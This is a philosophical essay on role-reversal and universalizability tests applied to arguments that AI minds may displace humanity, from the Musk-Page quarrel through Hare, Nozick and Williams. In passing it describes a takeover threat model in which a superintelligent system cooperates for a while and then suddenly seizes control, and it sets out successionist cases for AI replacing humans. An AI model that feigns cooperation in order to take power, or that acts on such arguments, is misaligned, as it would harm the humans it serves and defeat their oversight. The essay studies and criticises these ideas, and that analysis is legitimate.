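# Role-reversal tests for arguments about which minds may displace which

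## What displacement means and who defends it

In a role-reversal test, a critic takes the principle behind an argument about two parties, swaps the parties' positions, and checks whether the argument's defenders still accept the conclusion. The arguments tested here concern displacement, in which one kind of mind replaces another or takes over its resources or decision-making power. Some writers hold that artificial minds may or should displace humanity, and others that humans may keep the future for themselves. The best-known clash between these views was a quarrel between two technology executives in the summer of 2015.

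Elon Musk and Larry Page argued about intelligent machines at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, California. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and his friend Page still ran Google. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two of the guests and reconstructed the argument for the New York Times in *Ego, fear and money*. Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines. He said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". The physicist Max Tegmark, who was also at the party, sets out Page's position more fully in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free instead of stopping or enslaving them, the outcome is almost certain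 to be good. Musk kept asking Page what made him so confident.

Accounts differ on the date of the quarrel. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, places it at Musk's 2013 party, as does Time's *The control key* (2023). Tegmark was there and gives an exact day, 18 July 2015, so that is the safer date, though Musk often stayed at Page's house and the two may well have had the argument more than once. In Fortune (2023), Musk recalls replying, "Well, what team are you on Larry?" Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk told a federal court in April 2026 that OpenAI, which he co-founded and was by then suing, exists because of Page's insult. As the plaintiff, Musk had reasons to tell it that way, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury about a lost power struggle instead.

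Neither man's remarks yet amount to an argument for a principle about when one kind of mind may take another's place. Page still needed to explain why the best should win, and Musk why being on a team should decide the question.

### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism means giving a being more or less weight because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word in the 1970s by comparing speciesism with racism. A racist gives extra weight to the interests of his own race when interests clash, and a speciesist does the same for his own species. In Singer's sense, the charge applies only when interests clash and someone weighs them unequally because of species. By Tegmark's account, Page used the word more loosely, to mean treating some life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon rather than carbon. Metz and colleagues explain the word more broadly still, as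 favouring humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

The wide reading can't be right, because it makes anyone who objects to being killed by a machine a speciesist. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by imagining a fleet of aliens who are conscious, more advanced than we are, and on their way to kill every human and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. Similarly, nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans.

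The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Such a being is a moral patient. For utilitarians, this means that its welfare counts when working out which action does the most good. Non-utilitarians hold that moral status gives others reasons to act for the being's sake, and that these reasons may conflict with doing the most good overall. Some non-utilitarians also recognise a highest grade, full moral status. All beings who have it are equals, and there is a very strong presumption against killing any of them, even to save several others.

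The encyclopedia also separates status from special relationships. A parent has an extra reason not to kill her own child, but that doesn't give the child a higher status than the child next door. Musk's retort about teams may likewise be a claim about relationship. If so, he could grant a machine the same status as a human and still side with the humans, and Page's insult would not apply to him. It is a separate question whether belonging to the same species is enough like belonging to the same family.

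Most of the arguments on both sides assume that the artificial minds in question have interests. According to *Moral Status*, a chapter in a bioethics textbook from Cambridge University Press, only things with interests can have moral status. Paintings and cars have no interests, since nothing goes well or badly for them. If the successors also had none, Page's charge would fail, because preferring a driver to a car does not wrong the car. Yet Page told Tegmark over dinner that same evening that the question of machine consciousness was a red herring. He can hold both views only if something short of consciousness, such as having goals, is enough for interests, or if he thought digital life valuable for a reason unrelated to interests. Tegmark doesn't record which. Alexander disagrees with Page about consciousness and fears that a universe without it might be a total loss.

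Humanists also have reason to grant the assumption that the machine has interests, at least for the sake of argument, because they would win too easily against a machine without them. Not every argument needs the assumption. Someone could want AI to make the large decisions even if it had no inner life, provided it decided well. The arguments also don't depend on settling whether today's systems have interests, because they are mostly about minds that people may build later.

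### Five kinds of displacement

Page talked about merger and about competition, and Musk took him to mean destruction. These are three different futures, and writers on the subject describe at least two more.

The plainest form of displacement is *killing*, in which living people lose their lives against their will. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one much-discussed route to this, in which a single superintelligent system acts cooperatively for a while and then suddenly takes over.

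In *non-replacement*, the last generation has no children and nobody dies early. In a passage quoted in WORLD's *To breed or not to breed?*, Singer once asked whether it would be wrong for everyone to agree to this, and replied that for most people life is worth living. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, treat non-replacement as part of antinatalism, the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction. It doesn't require machines, but it becomes displacement once artificial minds inherit what the last humans leave. Singer's question assumes that everyone agrees, and forced sterilisation would be a different case.

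*Crowding out* leaves people alive and free to have children, but land, energy and income go increasingly to minds that use them more productively. This can happen without anyone attacking anyone else. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a shared human-AI future, warns that humanity may be replaced this way, as people stand by while economic forces erode human influence. Page's contest for resources looks like crowding out, at least in its early stages.

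Humans might also keep their lives and comforts but suffer a *loss of decision-making power*. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it if they no longer choose their goals or no longer achieve them. They also summarise three mechanisms that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans; in incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want; and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in settling humanity's future. Handover, the subject of a heated public dispute in late 2026, is the voluntary loss of decision-making power. Chin and colleagues add that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. That would be a misfortune but not a displacement,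 because nobody would have taken their place.

The remaining kind is *gradual transformation or merger*. Humans change in steps, through implants, genetic alteration or the copying of minds into software, until their descendants are no longer biologically human. It is arguable whether this displaces anyone, and the answer depends largely on who gets to change. If each person survives the change, nobody has lost a place. But Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium in New York where a biologist keen on merger remarked that only a select group would make the transition. For everyone else, that would look a lot like crowding out.

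Alexander doubts that merger will happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, guns or cars. Merging with AI would mean rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it is unclear in what sense it would still belong to the same person. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and engines could beat engines alone, but now the human adds nothing. The chess example is the strongest point, but it concerns only whether merged minds could compete, and people might want to merge for other reasons.

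An argument for one kind of displacement need not support another, because the kinds take different things from different people. If AI makes better decisions than any government, that is some reason to let it decide, just as a patient has reason to let a surgeon decide, but it is no reason for people to die. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) starts from a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world when we would sacrifice comparatively little. It concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. His premise about sacrifice doesn't support killing people, because they would lose a great deal. A generation that freely chose to have no children might lose little, though many would dispute even that.

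How much the kinds of displacement differ morally also depends on which account of moral status one accepts. For a non-utilitarian, killing is far worse than non-replacement, because the strong presumption against killing protects people who exist, and a child who is never conceived does not exist to be wronged. A utilitarian who adds up welfare has fewer grounds for separating the two. The fear and pain that killing causes count against it, as do the years of life that the victims lose, but a large enough gain in welfare could in principle outweigh these harms. *Eigenism* criticizes utilitarianism on this ground, arguing that if digital minds are cheaper to run, quicker to multiply and easier to keep happy, utilitarian logic requires humanity to replace itself.

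Objections to one kind of displacement don't easily transfer to another either. Musk's fear of destruction does not apply to a proposal for a last generation by consent. Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not want to replace humans by force, which rules out the alien fleet but leaves several of the other futures open.

Still, one kind of displacement may lead to another. People who have lost control of resources and decisions can't do much to protect their lives, so *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* groups the gradual ceding of control with sudden takeover as routes to extinction or permanent disempowerment. A defender of handover must therefore address the worry that it will lead to killing. But that worry is a forecast, and one can accept it without thinking that the principle behind handover permits killing.

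### Three families of writing

*Longtermist* writers hold that the welfare of the very large number of possible future beings is a main moral priority now. The philosopher Toby Ord writes that "Trillions of years lie ahead of us". *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, quotes this line and questions the word "us". Human bodies need air, water and food, which puts other galaxies out of reach, and there is a limit to how much a human mind can feel or think. The immense future may therefore have to belong to beings unlike present humans. Longtermism doesn't by itself imply that humans should be displaced, and many longtermists work to prevent human extinction. But its goal is to protect the value of the whole future, which leaves open who should live in it.

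*Successionist* writers see AI as humanity's rightful heir. Samuel uses the label "AI successionists" for people who would hand over the world to AI even if humans go extinct as a result. Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, wants a successor worthy of the role. Some of the reasoning has little to do with anyone's welfare. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in a February 2026 talk that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and that people should then embrace it with courage and pride, according to the abstract of *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026). Inevitability is a poor reason for pride, since plenty of inevitable things are bad. Sutton also shows how easy it is to confuse different kinds of displacement. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an exchange in which the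 writer David A. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, and Sutton replied that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA. That may answer a worry about the species changing or dying out, but it doesn't address the harm to the people who would be killed.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view appeals to people close to AI development because they feel a tension between their work and its dangers, and successionism lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. That may be right, but a comforting belief can still be true, and the essay traces other comforting beliefs to the same tension, such as the belief that it is better if the good guys build AI.

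*Humanist* writers hold that people may give special weight to humanity because it is theirs or because it is human. Musk's question about teams is a brief version of this view, and the philosopher Bernard Williams gave its best-known defence. Samuel, also a humanist, rejects the idea of value from a cosmic vantage point, arguing that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". Other humanists care more about self-government than survival. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes mainly for people who think humanity is worth preserving. She warns that much of what makes human life worth having may be lost even if humans live on as the comfortable wards of a benevolent AI. She asks what democracy could mean in such a world, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to it.

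The families overlap. Shiller argues from the good of future generations, as a longtermist might, and reaches a successionist conclusion. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, wants artificial heirs because they could make human lives more meaningful, a human-centred reason that doesn't require displacing any human. People also move between families. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humans, and Teslo thinks he has accepted that possibility. But someone could write the same sentence expecting humans either to vanish or to stay at home and watch.

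### Torres's objection to the word "successionism"

Émile P. Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's hopes for posthumanity who reports having spent ten years in the movement that holds them, objects to the term "AI successionism". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term draws attention to one way of replacing biological humans and away from a more common one. AI successionists would build autonomous systems from scratch and let them take over, like an invasive species on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that and want posthumans who are transformed versions of people, perhaps of themselves, with enhanced bodies or uploaded minds. On Torres's account, both camps want to replace our biological species but disagree about what should replace it.

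This point about classification is right, so transformation needs its own place among the kinds of displacement. The point is a little harsh on Samuel, whose article does distinguish transhumanists, who want to keep some version of humanity going, from the other guests at the symposium. But her definition, which Torres quotes, covers only the machines.

Torres goes further, distinguishing a "coexistence view", on which biological humans live alongside posthumans, from a "replacement view", on which biological humans disappear. Torres argues that coexistence is implausible because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up finite resources, so posthumans would have no reason to keep them. The "pro-extinctionists", as Torres counts them, therefore include people who have never called for extinction, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that humans must merge with machines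 to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

This argument moves from what would happen to what people want. If Torres's forecast is right, advocates of coexistence are badly mistaken, and perhaps reckless, but that wouldn't mean they favour the result. The forecast also assumes that the powerful keep the less powerful around only while they are useful, which is one of the claims in dispute.

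The two camps also need different justifications. A person who hopes to be transformed can appeal to her own interests because she expects to be there afterwards, while an AI successionist has to justify the change to people who won't be. If Alexander is right that merger won't come by default, many people who hope to be transformed may instead be replaced, and their reasons for wanting transformation won't apply to replacement.

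## How a role-reversal test works and what it can prove

To test what Page and Musk said to each other, we first have to restate it as principles. Most arguments about displacement fit the form *x may displace y when x and y stand in relation R*. Page's R might be "x competes better for resources than y". Musk's retort also fits if R is "x is on my team and y isn't", but the word "my" is a problem because a machine could use it too.

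A role-reversal test keeps the principle the same and changes the case in one of three ways. The label swap exchanges the two parties, the standpoint swap makes the defender of the principle answer from the losing side, and iteration moves to the next pair that stands in relation R. These are easiest to follow with the principle *the smarter may displace the less smart*, which is too crude for most people to hold as it stands.

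### Three tests on one principle

In a *label swap*, the critic first describes a case as fully as possible. Suppose machine *a* is smarter than human *b* and wants the land *b* lives on. By the toy principle, *a* may displace *b*. The critic then exchanges *a* and *b* throughout the description and changes nothing else. Now the human is smarter and wants the land the machine lives on, so by the same principle the human may displace the machine. A defender who rejects this second verdict was relying on something about machines, not on smartness.

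By the toy principle, people could delete digital minds that are less intelligent than they are. Many defenders would readily accept this. It is harder to accept for anyone who thinks, as Page did by Tegmark's account, that people should let digital minds be free, because the first digital minds with interests of their own may well be less intelligent than people. Alexander's alien fleet is similar to the label swap, but he keeps humans on the losing side and replaces the machines with aliens, to find out whether the defender cares about superiority or just likes machines.

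Swapping the labels is a weak test by itself. The philosopher J. L. Mackie distinguished three stages of universalization, which means making a moral judgement hold for everyone alike, and Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* describes how much changes between the first and the second. At the first stage, a judgement can't depend on the mere fact that one person is not another. An ascetic who forbids himself indulgences must also condemn them in others. But a strong man can still universalize the survival of the fittest, since he can say that a stronger man would be entitled to do the same. At the second stage, he has to imagine himself in the weak man's place, where the principle may look less attractive.

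The *standpoint swap* is that second step. The facts stay the same, so *a* is still smarter and *b* still loses, but the defender has to answer as *b*, with *b*'s interests and attachments. He must be willing to be displaced, not just agree that his displacement follows from the principle.

A human who argues for succession usually hasn't passed the test, even though he seems to be in *b*'s place already. The loss he accepts may fall on later generations, or he may expect to be among those who merge. To pass, he has to accept that he would soon lose his own home, income or life to something smarter.

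*Iteration* applies the same principle to another pair of minds. If humans may displace chimpanzees because humans are smarter, then anything smarter than humans may displace humans. "Smarter than" is also transitive, so anything smarter than humans is smarter than chimpanzees and may displace them too. Every mind below the top is therefore open to displacement by every mind above it. If intelligence has no upper limit, no mind has a secure place, and a successionist who hopes for a worthy heir must accept that a smarter mind may displace that heir, even a year later.

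### From the Golden Rule to anonymity

The standpoint swap derives from the Golden Rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." The negative form, sometimes called the silver rule, forbids doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. It bears most directly on displacement, where the main complaint is about harm. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* argues that the rule was narrow in scope at first. Among the ancient Hebrews it probably presupposed the existing conventions between clan members, neighbours and friends. Confucius made it the centre of his philosophy, but later Confucians interpreted it in terms of fixed social roles, with a proper portion for each station. In traditional cultures the "others" were mostly one's peers, people of the same class, sex, occupation or extended family, and a rule for peers gives little help when one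 party is far more capable than the other.

The Roman Stoic Seneca supplied the version for unequals. His letter *On Master and Slave* advises a friend to "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." This adds a third party, someone more powerful than the master. The master should treat his slave as he would want that person to treat him. The same arrangement allows the test to be repeated.

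Seneca backs the advice with stories about luck. Callistus's master had put him up for sale, and Seneca later saw the master turned away at Callistus's door while other visitors went in. Young men on their way to the senate ended up as shepherds. When a reader objects that he has no master, Seneca replies that the reader is still young and may yet have one. This appeal to prudence works only on people who might lose their position, and a machine certain of its own could ignore it. The maxim doesn't depend on that risk, though, because a master can ask how he would want a superior to treat him even if he will never have one.

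The letter has two limits. First, Seneca defends kindness to slaves but dismisses the charge that he is inviting them to go free. His maxim governs how the superior behaves and leaves the ranking in place, so it might rule out a cruel handover but allow a gentle one. Second, he does not apply the maxim to animals. He praises his friend for correcting slaves with words alone, on the ground that "only dumb animals need the thong."

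The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, found the Golden Rule imprecise. Someone might want another person's help in wrongdoing and be willing to help in return, which the rule as worded would permit. Two people also need not always treat each other identically, since their circumstances and even their natures may differ. He therefore restated the rule as a prohibition. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, the mere fact that they are different people can't make it right for A to treat B that way. There must be a difference in their natures or circumstances that can be stated as a reasonable ground for the different treatment. Sidgwick thought this principle self-evident but modest, since it only puts the burden of proof on whoever treats another person in a way he would complain about if it were done to him.

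The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare tried to draw stronger conclusions from the idea by treating it as a matter of logic. Lemasters's *Hare on Universalizability* sets out the argument of Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A judgement is universalizable if it commits the speaker to making the same judgement about anything that is like its subject, either exactly or in the relevant respects. Hare held that moral judgements are universalizable and also prescriptive, so anyone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" also accepts the instruction "let me do this".

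Hare's example has three people in a row, like Seneca's. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B is tempted to say that he ought to imprison A. If he means this as a moral judgement, he accepts that anyone in his position ought to imprison his debtor, so he must also accept that C ought to imprison B. Since "ought" is prescriptive, B must then accept "let C put me into prison". He can't sincerely do so, so he has to withdraw his judgement about A.

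The argument doesn't depend on what C is likely to do. B doesn't need to have a creditor, because he can imagine a case exactly like the real one with the roles exchanged. Hare points out that if a critic asks B what he *would* say if he were A, B can answer that this would be A's opinion and not his. So the critic should ask what B says now, speaking as himself, about a case in which he is the victim. Universalizability provides the label swap, and prescriptivity turns it into a standpoint swap.

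Alasdair MacIntyre, one of the critics Lemasters discusses, denied that all moral judgements are universalizable. A pacifist may believe he ought to stay out of a war and still refuse to condemn responsible people who fight in it. MacIntyre thought Hare had mistaken a liberal demand that everyone face the same standard for the logic of morality itself. He may be right about personal ideals. Someone could decide to leave his own descendants' future to machines without holding that others ought to do the same. But a principle of displacement concerns what one party may do to another, and a purely personal decision can't justify that.

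Economists and political theorists use a formal condition called *anonymity* that resembles the label swap. It is one of four conditions set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that meets all four. Each vote is written as 1 for the first option or −1 for the second, and a rule *f* turns the list of votes into a decision. Anonymity requires *f* to give the same decision when the list is reordered.

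Suppose a machine and a human vote on whether the machine should displace the human. The machine votes 1 (for) and the human votes −1 (against), and then they exchange votes. Anonymity requires the decision rule *f* to give the same result both times, so *f*(1, −1) = *f*(−1, 1). Majority rule passes because it gives a tie both times. A rule that makes the machine a dictator fails because the decision changes from 1 to −1. A rule that gives the machine's vote a permanently larger weight fails for the same reason.

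But suppose the rule gives extra weight to whichever voter is smarter, and the two voters swap intelligence as well as votes. Then the smarter voter wins in both cases, so the rule treats the parties alike. Anonymity, like the label swap, detects only a bias tied to a particular party and doesn't determine which features may carry weight.

May's framework also assumes a fixed set of individuals, but displacement can change who exists. Theorists have extended the framework to outcomes with different populations, though it is not obvious how to exchange positions with someone who exists in only one outcome. Similar difficulties arise for the veil of ignorance, where people choose without knowing which of the affected parties they will be.

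### Bostrom and Ord's reversal test

The role-reversal test differs from a well-known test with nearly the same name, which the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) use in *The Reversal Test* to detect status quo bias. They define this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60.2 percent wanted to keep it, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent wanted to keep their less reliable service, and only 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

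The test applies when someone opposes changing a quantity. If they think raising it would be bad, the critic asks about lowering it. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is better than those just above and below it. Few levels on a long scale are better than their neighbors on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but would be horrified by a plan to reduce it. Such people may have an answer, for instance that the transition would be too burdensome or that the potential harm outweighs the potential benefit. If they have none, there is reason to suspect bias.

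Bostrom and Ord's reversal test considers changes to a quantity, without having any parties change places. For displacement, the quantity might be the share of large decisions that machines make. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering today's share has to explain why. Someone who wants to cut the share to zero passes the test, even if he can't say why humans should decide for machines when machines may not decide for humans.

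May's conditions help distinguish the two tests. Anonymity requires treating the parties alike, while neutrality, another of his conditions, requires treating the options alike, so reversing everyone's vote reverses the decision. Status quo bias violates neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that breaches of neutrality can be justified, as when a jury starts from a presumption of innocence. By the same reasoning, a person could demand overwhelming support for any displacement, whether by humans or machines, and still be even-handed between them.

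Bostrom and Ord's test would be a weak tool for assessing arguments about replacing humanity, which is one of the largest changes possible. They grant that the test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, because a long stretch of the scale is more likely to contain a peak.

### How a role-reversal test can fail

The easiest way to get around a label swap is to tailor the principle to the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with separating two things that earlier philosophers had confused. A principle is universal if it refers to no individuals, and general if it covers a wide class of cases. So a principle can be universal and extremely specific. "Minds that evolved on the third planet of a yellow star may displace minds built there in factories" refers to no individuals, so a humanist can endorse it as universal.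 He can also accept that machines would be allowed to displace humans if the machines had evolved and the humans had been built in factories, since he knows that will never happen.

This resembles a complaint by Don Locke, another critic Lemasters discusses, who thought Hare's principle reduced to the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different. The complaint is justified if the test uses only the label swap. The standpoint swap is harder to pass dishonestly, because the humanist must sincerely accept being the factory-built mind that someone clears away.

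Some people, whom Hare called fanatics, will accept even that. A fanatical creditor believes so firmly in punishing debtors that he says C should imprison him too, and he can say so without contradicting himself. Gardner (2008), in *Moving Beyond Universalizability*, writes that the method leaves the person using it "mute in the face of fanaticism". Hare first replied that people are more easily fanatical when their own suffering is only hypothetical, and that imagining it vividly would cure most of them. His reply is relevant to anyone who calmly accepts the end of humanity at some date after their own death.

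Hare later tried to close the gap completely. On his revised view, an ideal is just another preference, weighted only by how many people hold it and how strongly. Letting one's own ideal override the stronger desires of others is then a kind of egoism. The fanatic, like everyone else, must add up everyone's preferences, which leads to a form of utilitarianism. Many philosophers doubted that the meaning of "ought" alone could establish this. The revision would also settle too much in advance in arguments about displacement. If enough digital minds wanted the planet strongly enough, their preferences would outweigh everyone else's, whatever reasons a non-utilitarian gave against displacement.

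It is better to concede that the fanatic passes the test, since passing it establishes little. A creditor willing to go to prison for his principle has shown that he is consistent, but he hasn't obtained his debtor's agreement. In the same way, a successionist who would give up his own life for a better mind has consented only for himself.

The opposite problem arises when losers object too much. *The Golden Rule*, by Taylor, gives the standard example of a judge who imagines himself as the convicted criminal. He would want a very light sentence, so it seems he ought to give one. But the judge must also imagine himself as the victim and as the next victim. In their positions, even the criminal would probably want judges to pass sentence. A loser's objection therefore counts but doesn't settle the matter, and it counts for more if he would still make it from the other positions. A human who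 wants the whole galaxy kept empty so that he can look at it would have trouble doing that, as would a machine that wants every atom in it.

The losing party may also have no point of view to imagine. Hare was willing to suppose himself a stove, a mountain or a tree, but he added that the exercise is idle, since he couldn't care what happened to him if he became one. Imagining oneself as a machine is idle too if the machine has no more inner life than a stove. We can't tell whether the exercise is idle if we don't know whether the machine has an inner life.

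### Which differences count

Sidgwick allowed A and B to treat each other differently if there was a reasonable ground, and the parties to a displacement differ in plenty of ways. Four differences come up often enough to need names:

- *Doubtful consciousness*: one party certainly has experiences and the other may have none.
- *Existing versus merely possible beings*: one party is here to lose something, and the other will exist only if someone creates it.
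- *Maker versus made*: one party built the other, and may owe it care or claim a say over it.
- *Irreversibility*: one outcome leaves room for second thoughts and the other does not.

Hare allows B to count such a difference as relevant only if he is prepared to count the same property when other people have it. Together with Sidgwick's demand for a reasonable ground, this gives a usable rule. A difference is relevant, rather than invented for the occasion, if the defender can state it without naming a party, can explain why it bears on the kind of displacement in question, and will stand by it when it works against him.

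Being made of carbon does badly in a role-reversal test as a reason why some minds may displace others. A humanist can state this reason without naming anyone, but it is hard to say what carbon has to do with losing one's home, and few humans would accept eviction by carbon-based machines if they learned that they were made of silicon.

Having made the other party is a better justification, but it does not permit killing. Parents make their children, and nobody infers that they may kill them. If aliens turned out to have designed the human race, most people would not concede that the aliens could now destroy it. Being the maker might still support a smaller claim, such as a say in what one's creation does while it is young, or the right not to make it at all.

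The test also applies to doubt about consciousness. In the reversed case, a machine is sure of its own experiences but unsure whether humans have any. A human it might displace would want it to investigate before doing anything drastic, and would hardly accept "I wasn't certain about you" as an excuse. A humanist who relies on doubt about machine consciousness should then accept the same duty to investigate.

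The difference between existing and possible beings seems easier to defend. Suppose that machines already exist and humans are only a design in a file. A humanist can consistently say that the machines do nobody an injustice by leaving the file closed. Hare would have disagreed. He reasoned that if I am glad to exist, I endorse my parents' creating me, and so must, other things being equal, endorse creating others like me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether he described this gladness correctly. A person may be glad that there is more life of her kind, which would support creating more of it, or glad that she in particular exists, which is harder to extend to strangers. People on both sides can give reasons that don't depend on which party they belong to, so the difference could be morally relevant and isn't merely an excuse for favoring one's own party.

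The fact that an act cannot be undone is a reason against it, whoever would do it. It is a reason not to let humanity die out, and it would be an equally strong reason for humans not to erase the only digital civilisation.

### What the results mean

An argument *survives* if its defender accepts the verdict after each swap, or can point to a relevant difference that explains why the verdict should change. It *collapses* if he rejects a verdict and can't point to such a difference. It *survives with a concession* if he can keep it only by accepting something that he or most other people would otherwise refuse, or by narrowing the principle until it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. The toy principle, for example, survives with a concession if its defender is content for clever people to displace duller ones, and collapses if he rejects that but can't say why machines should be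 different.

The result of a role-reversal test depends on who is defending the argument. The same principle may fail for one defender but survive for another who is willing to accept everything it implies, including terrible conclusions.

A principle can survive a role-reversal test and still be false. "No mind may ever displace another" and "any mind may displace any other" both pass the label swap, since neither mentions anyone in particular. A determined believer in either could accept the losing position, however many times the test was repeated. The two principles contradict each other, so at least one is false, even though someone can hold it consistently. Hare himself said that no moral judgement of substance follows from universalizability alone. In his debtor case, the facts, the logic of "ought" and B's own inclinations are enough to make B reject a judgement, but they don't determine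 what should replace it.

Collapse is similarly limited. It removes one principle's support for a conclusion, but the conclusion may have other support. Even if being smarter is no reason for machines to take over the large decisions, the fact that they would make those decisions better might be, and the critic has to test that principle separately.

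## Superior intelligence as a ground for displacement

Few people would defend the toy principle that the smarter may displace the less smart. A more careful version of the argument relies on moral status:

1. A being with greater mental capacities has higher moral status.
2. When the interests of two beings conflict, the one with higher status takes priority.
3. Future AI systems will have much greater mental capacities than humans.
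4. So when their interests conflict with ours, they may displace us.

For the argument to work, the third premise must be that machines surpass humans in whatever gives humans their moral status, perhaps self-awareness or the ability to act on reasons. Greater intelligence alone isn't enough, because a system without interests has no moral status, even if it can prove difficult theorems. Some future machines may meet that condition, and most of the philosophical dispute is about the first two premises.

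Even if all three premises are true, they don't support every kind of displacement. Priority in conflicts could justify crowding out and, if strong enough, killing. It doesn't justify handover, which depends on who makes better decisions rather than whose life counts for more.

Most people rely on something like the first two premises when they eat meat. McMahan (2009) observes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that people who have to defend treating humans and animals differently usually cite superior human capacities, such as self-consciousness and acting for reasons. If those capacities entitle us to eat pigs, it is awkward to deny that still greater capacities would entitle a machine to something similar.

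### Nozick's visitors

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick applied the iteration test to this idea. He asked whether beings from another galaxy would be justified in using us for their own ends if they stood to us as people usually think we stand to animals. He described a view that ranks all organisms on one scale and gives each of them one of three statuses. Status 1 forbids sacrificing a being for any other organism. Status 2 permits it only for the sake of beings higher on the scale, and status 3 also permits it for beings at the same level. Most people would put animals in status 3 and themselves in status 1, but Nozick suggested that humans might have status 2, which would permit sacrificing them for higher beings.

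Human experience can't rule this out. A morality that puts people in status 2 implies the same verdicts as one that puts them in status 1 until they meet someone higher on the scale. People may feel sure that nobody could ever be entitled to sacrifice them, but they formed that conviction without ever having met such a superior.

Nozick then imagined visitors who claim moral authority as well as intelligence. As children they pass through every stage of moral development our psychologists can identify, and they say they then go through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but from there they see that they may sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. Nozick replied that a later stage isn't always a better one, since senility also comes after the other stages of life.

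He also asked whether a person who may not sacrifice one human for another may sacrifice a human for the higher beings. Anyone who builds a successor at other people's expense is in this position. The builder isn't the superior being, so he needs a principle that lets one inferior being sacrifice others for a superior one, and the four-step argument contains no such principle.

A meat-eater who accepts the first two premises must let the visitors eat him. But Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the same book, points out that arguments from consistency reveal a conflict without settling which view to change. The meat-eater could give up meat, submit to the visitors, or look for a different principle.

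### Williams's reply and the threshold

Bernard Williams suggests a different principle, almost in passing, in *The Human Prejudice*. He reports Nozick as arguing for vegetarianism on the ground that if we claim the right to eat animals because they are less smart than us, we must grant the same right over us to visitors who exceed us by as much as we exceed the animals. (In Nozick's book, the visitors appear only in a series of questions, and his case against eating meat is that the extra pleasure doesn't justify the harm.) Williams answers that the meat-eater may care about the animals' absolute level of understanding rather than how far it falls below ours.

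Suppose a pig's mental capacity is 2, a human's is 10 and a visitor's is 18. On the distance principle, *x* may sacrifice *y* if *x* exceeds *y* by at least 8, so humans may sacrifice pigs and visitors may sacrifice humans. On the absolute principle, *x* may sacrifice *y* only if *y* falls below a fixed threshold, say 5. Humans may still sacrifice pigs, but visitors may not sacrifice humans, however high the visitors' score.

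The threshold principle passes the label swap because it doesn't mention humans. If people one day create digital minds with a score of 6 and remain at 10 themselves, the principle also forbids people to sacrifice those minds, which some humanists won't like. The threshold protects humans only against being outranked. If a trillion digital minds are above it too, each has as good a claim to land and energy as any human, and humans could end up with a very small share.

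The standpoint swap is harder to pass. Unlike Hare's stove, a pig presumably has experiences, and a meat-eater who imagines having a pig's mind and life may not be willing to be eaten. If he isn't, the threshold is too high.

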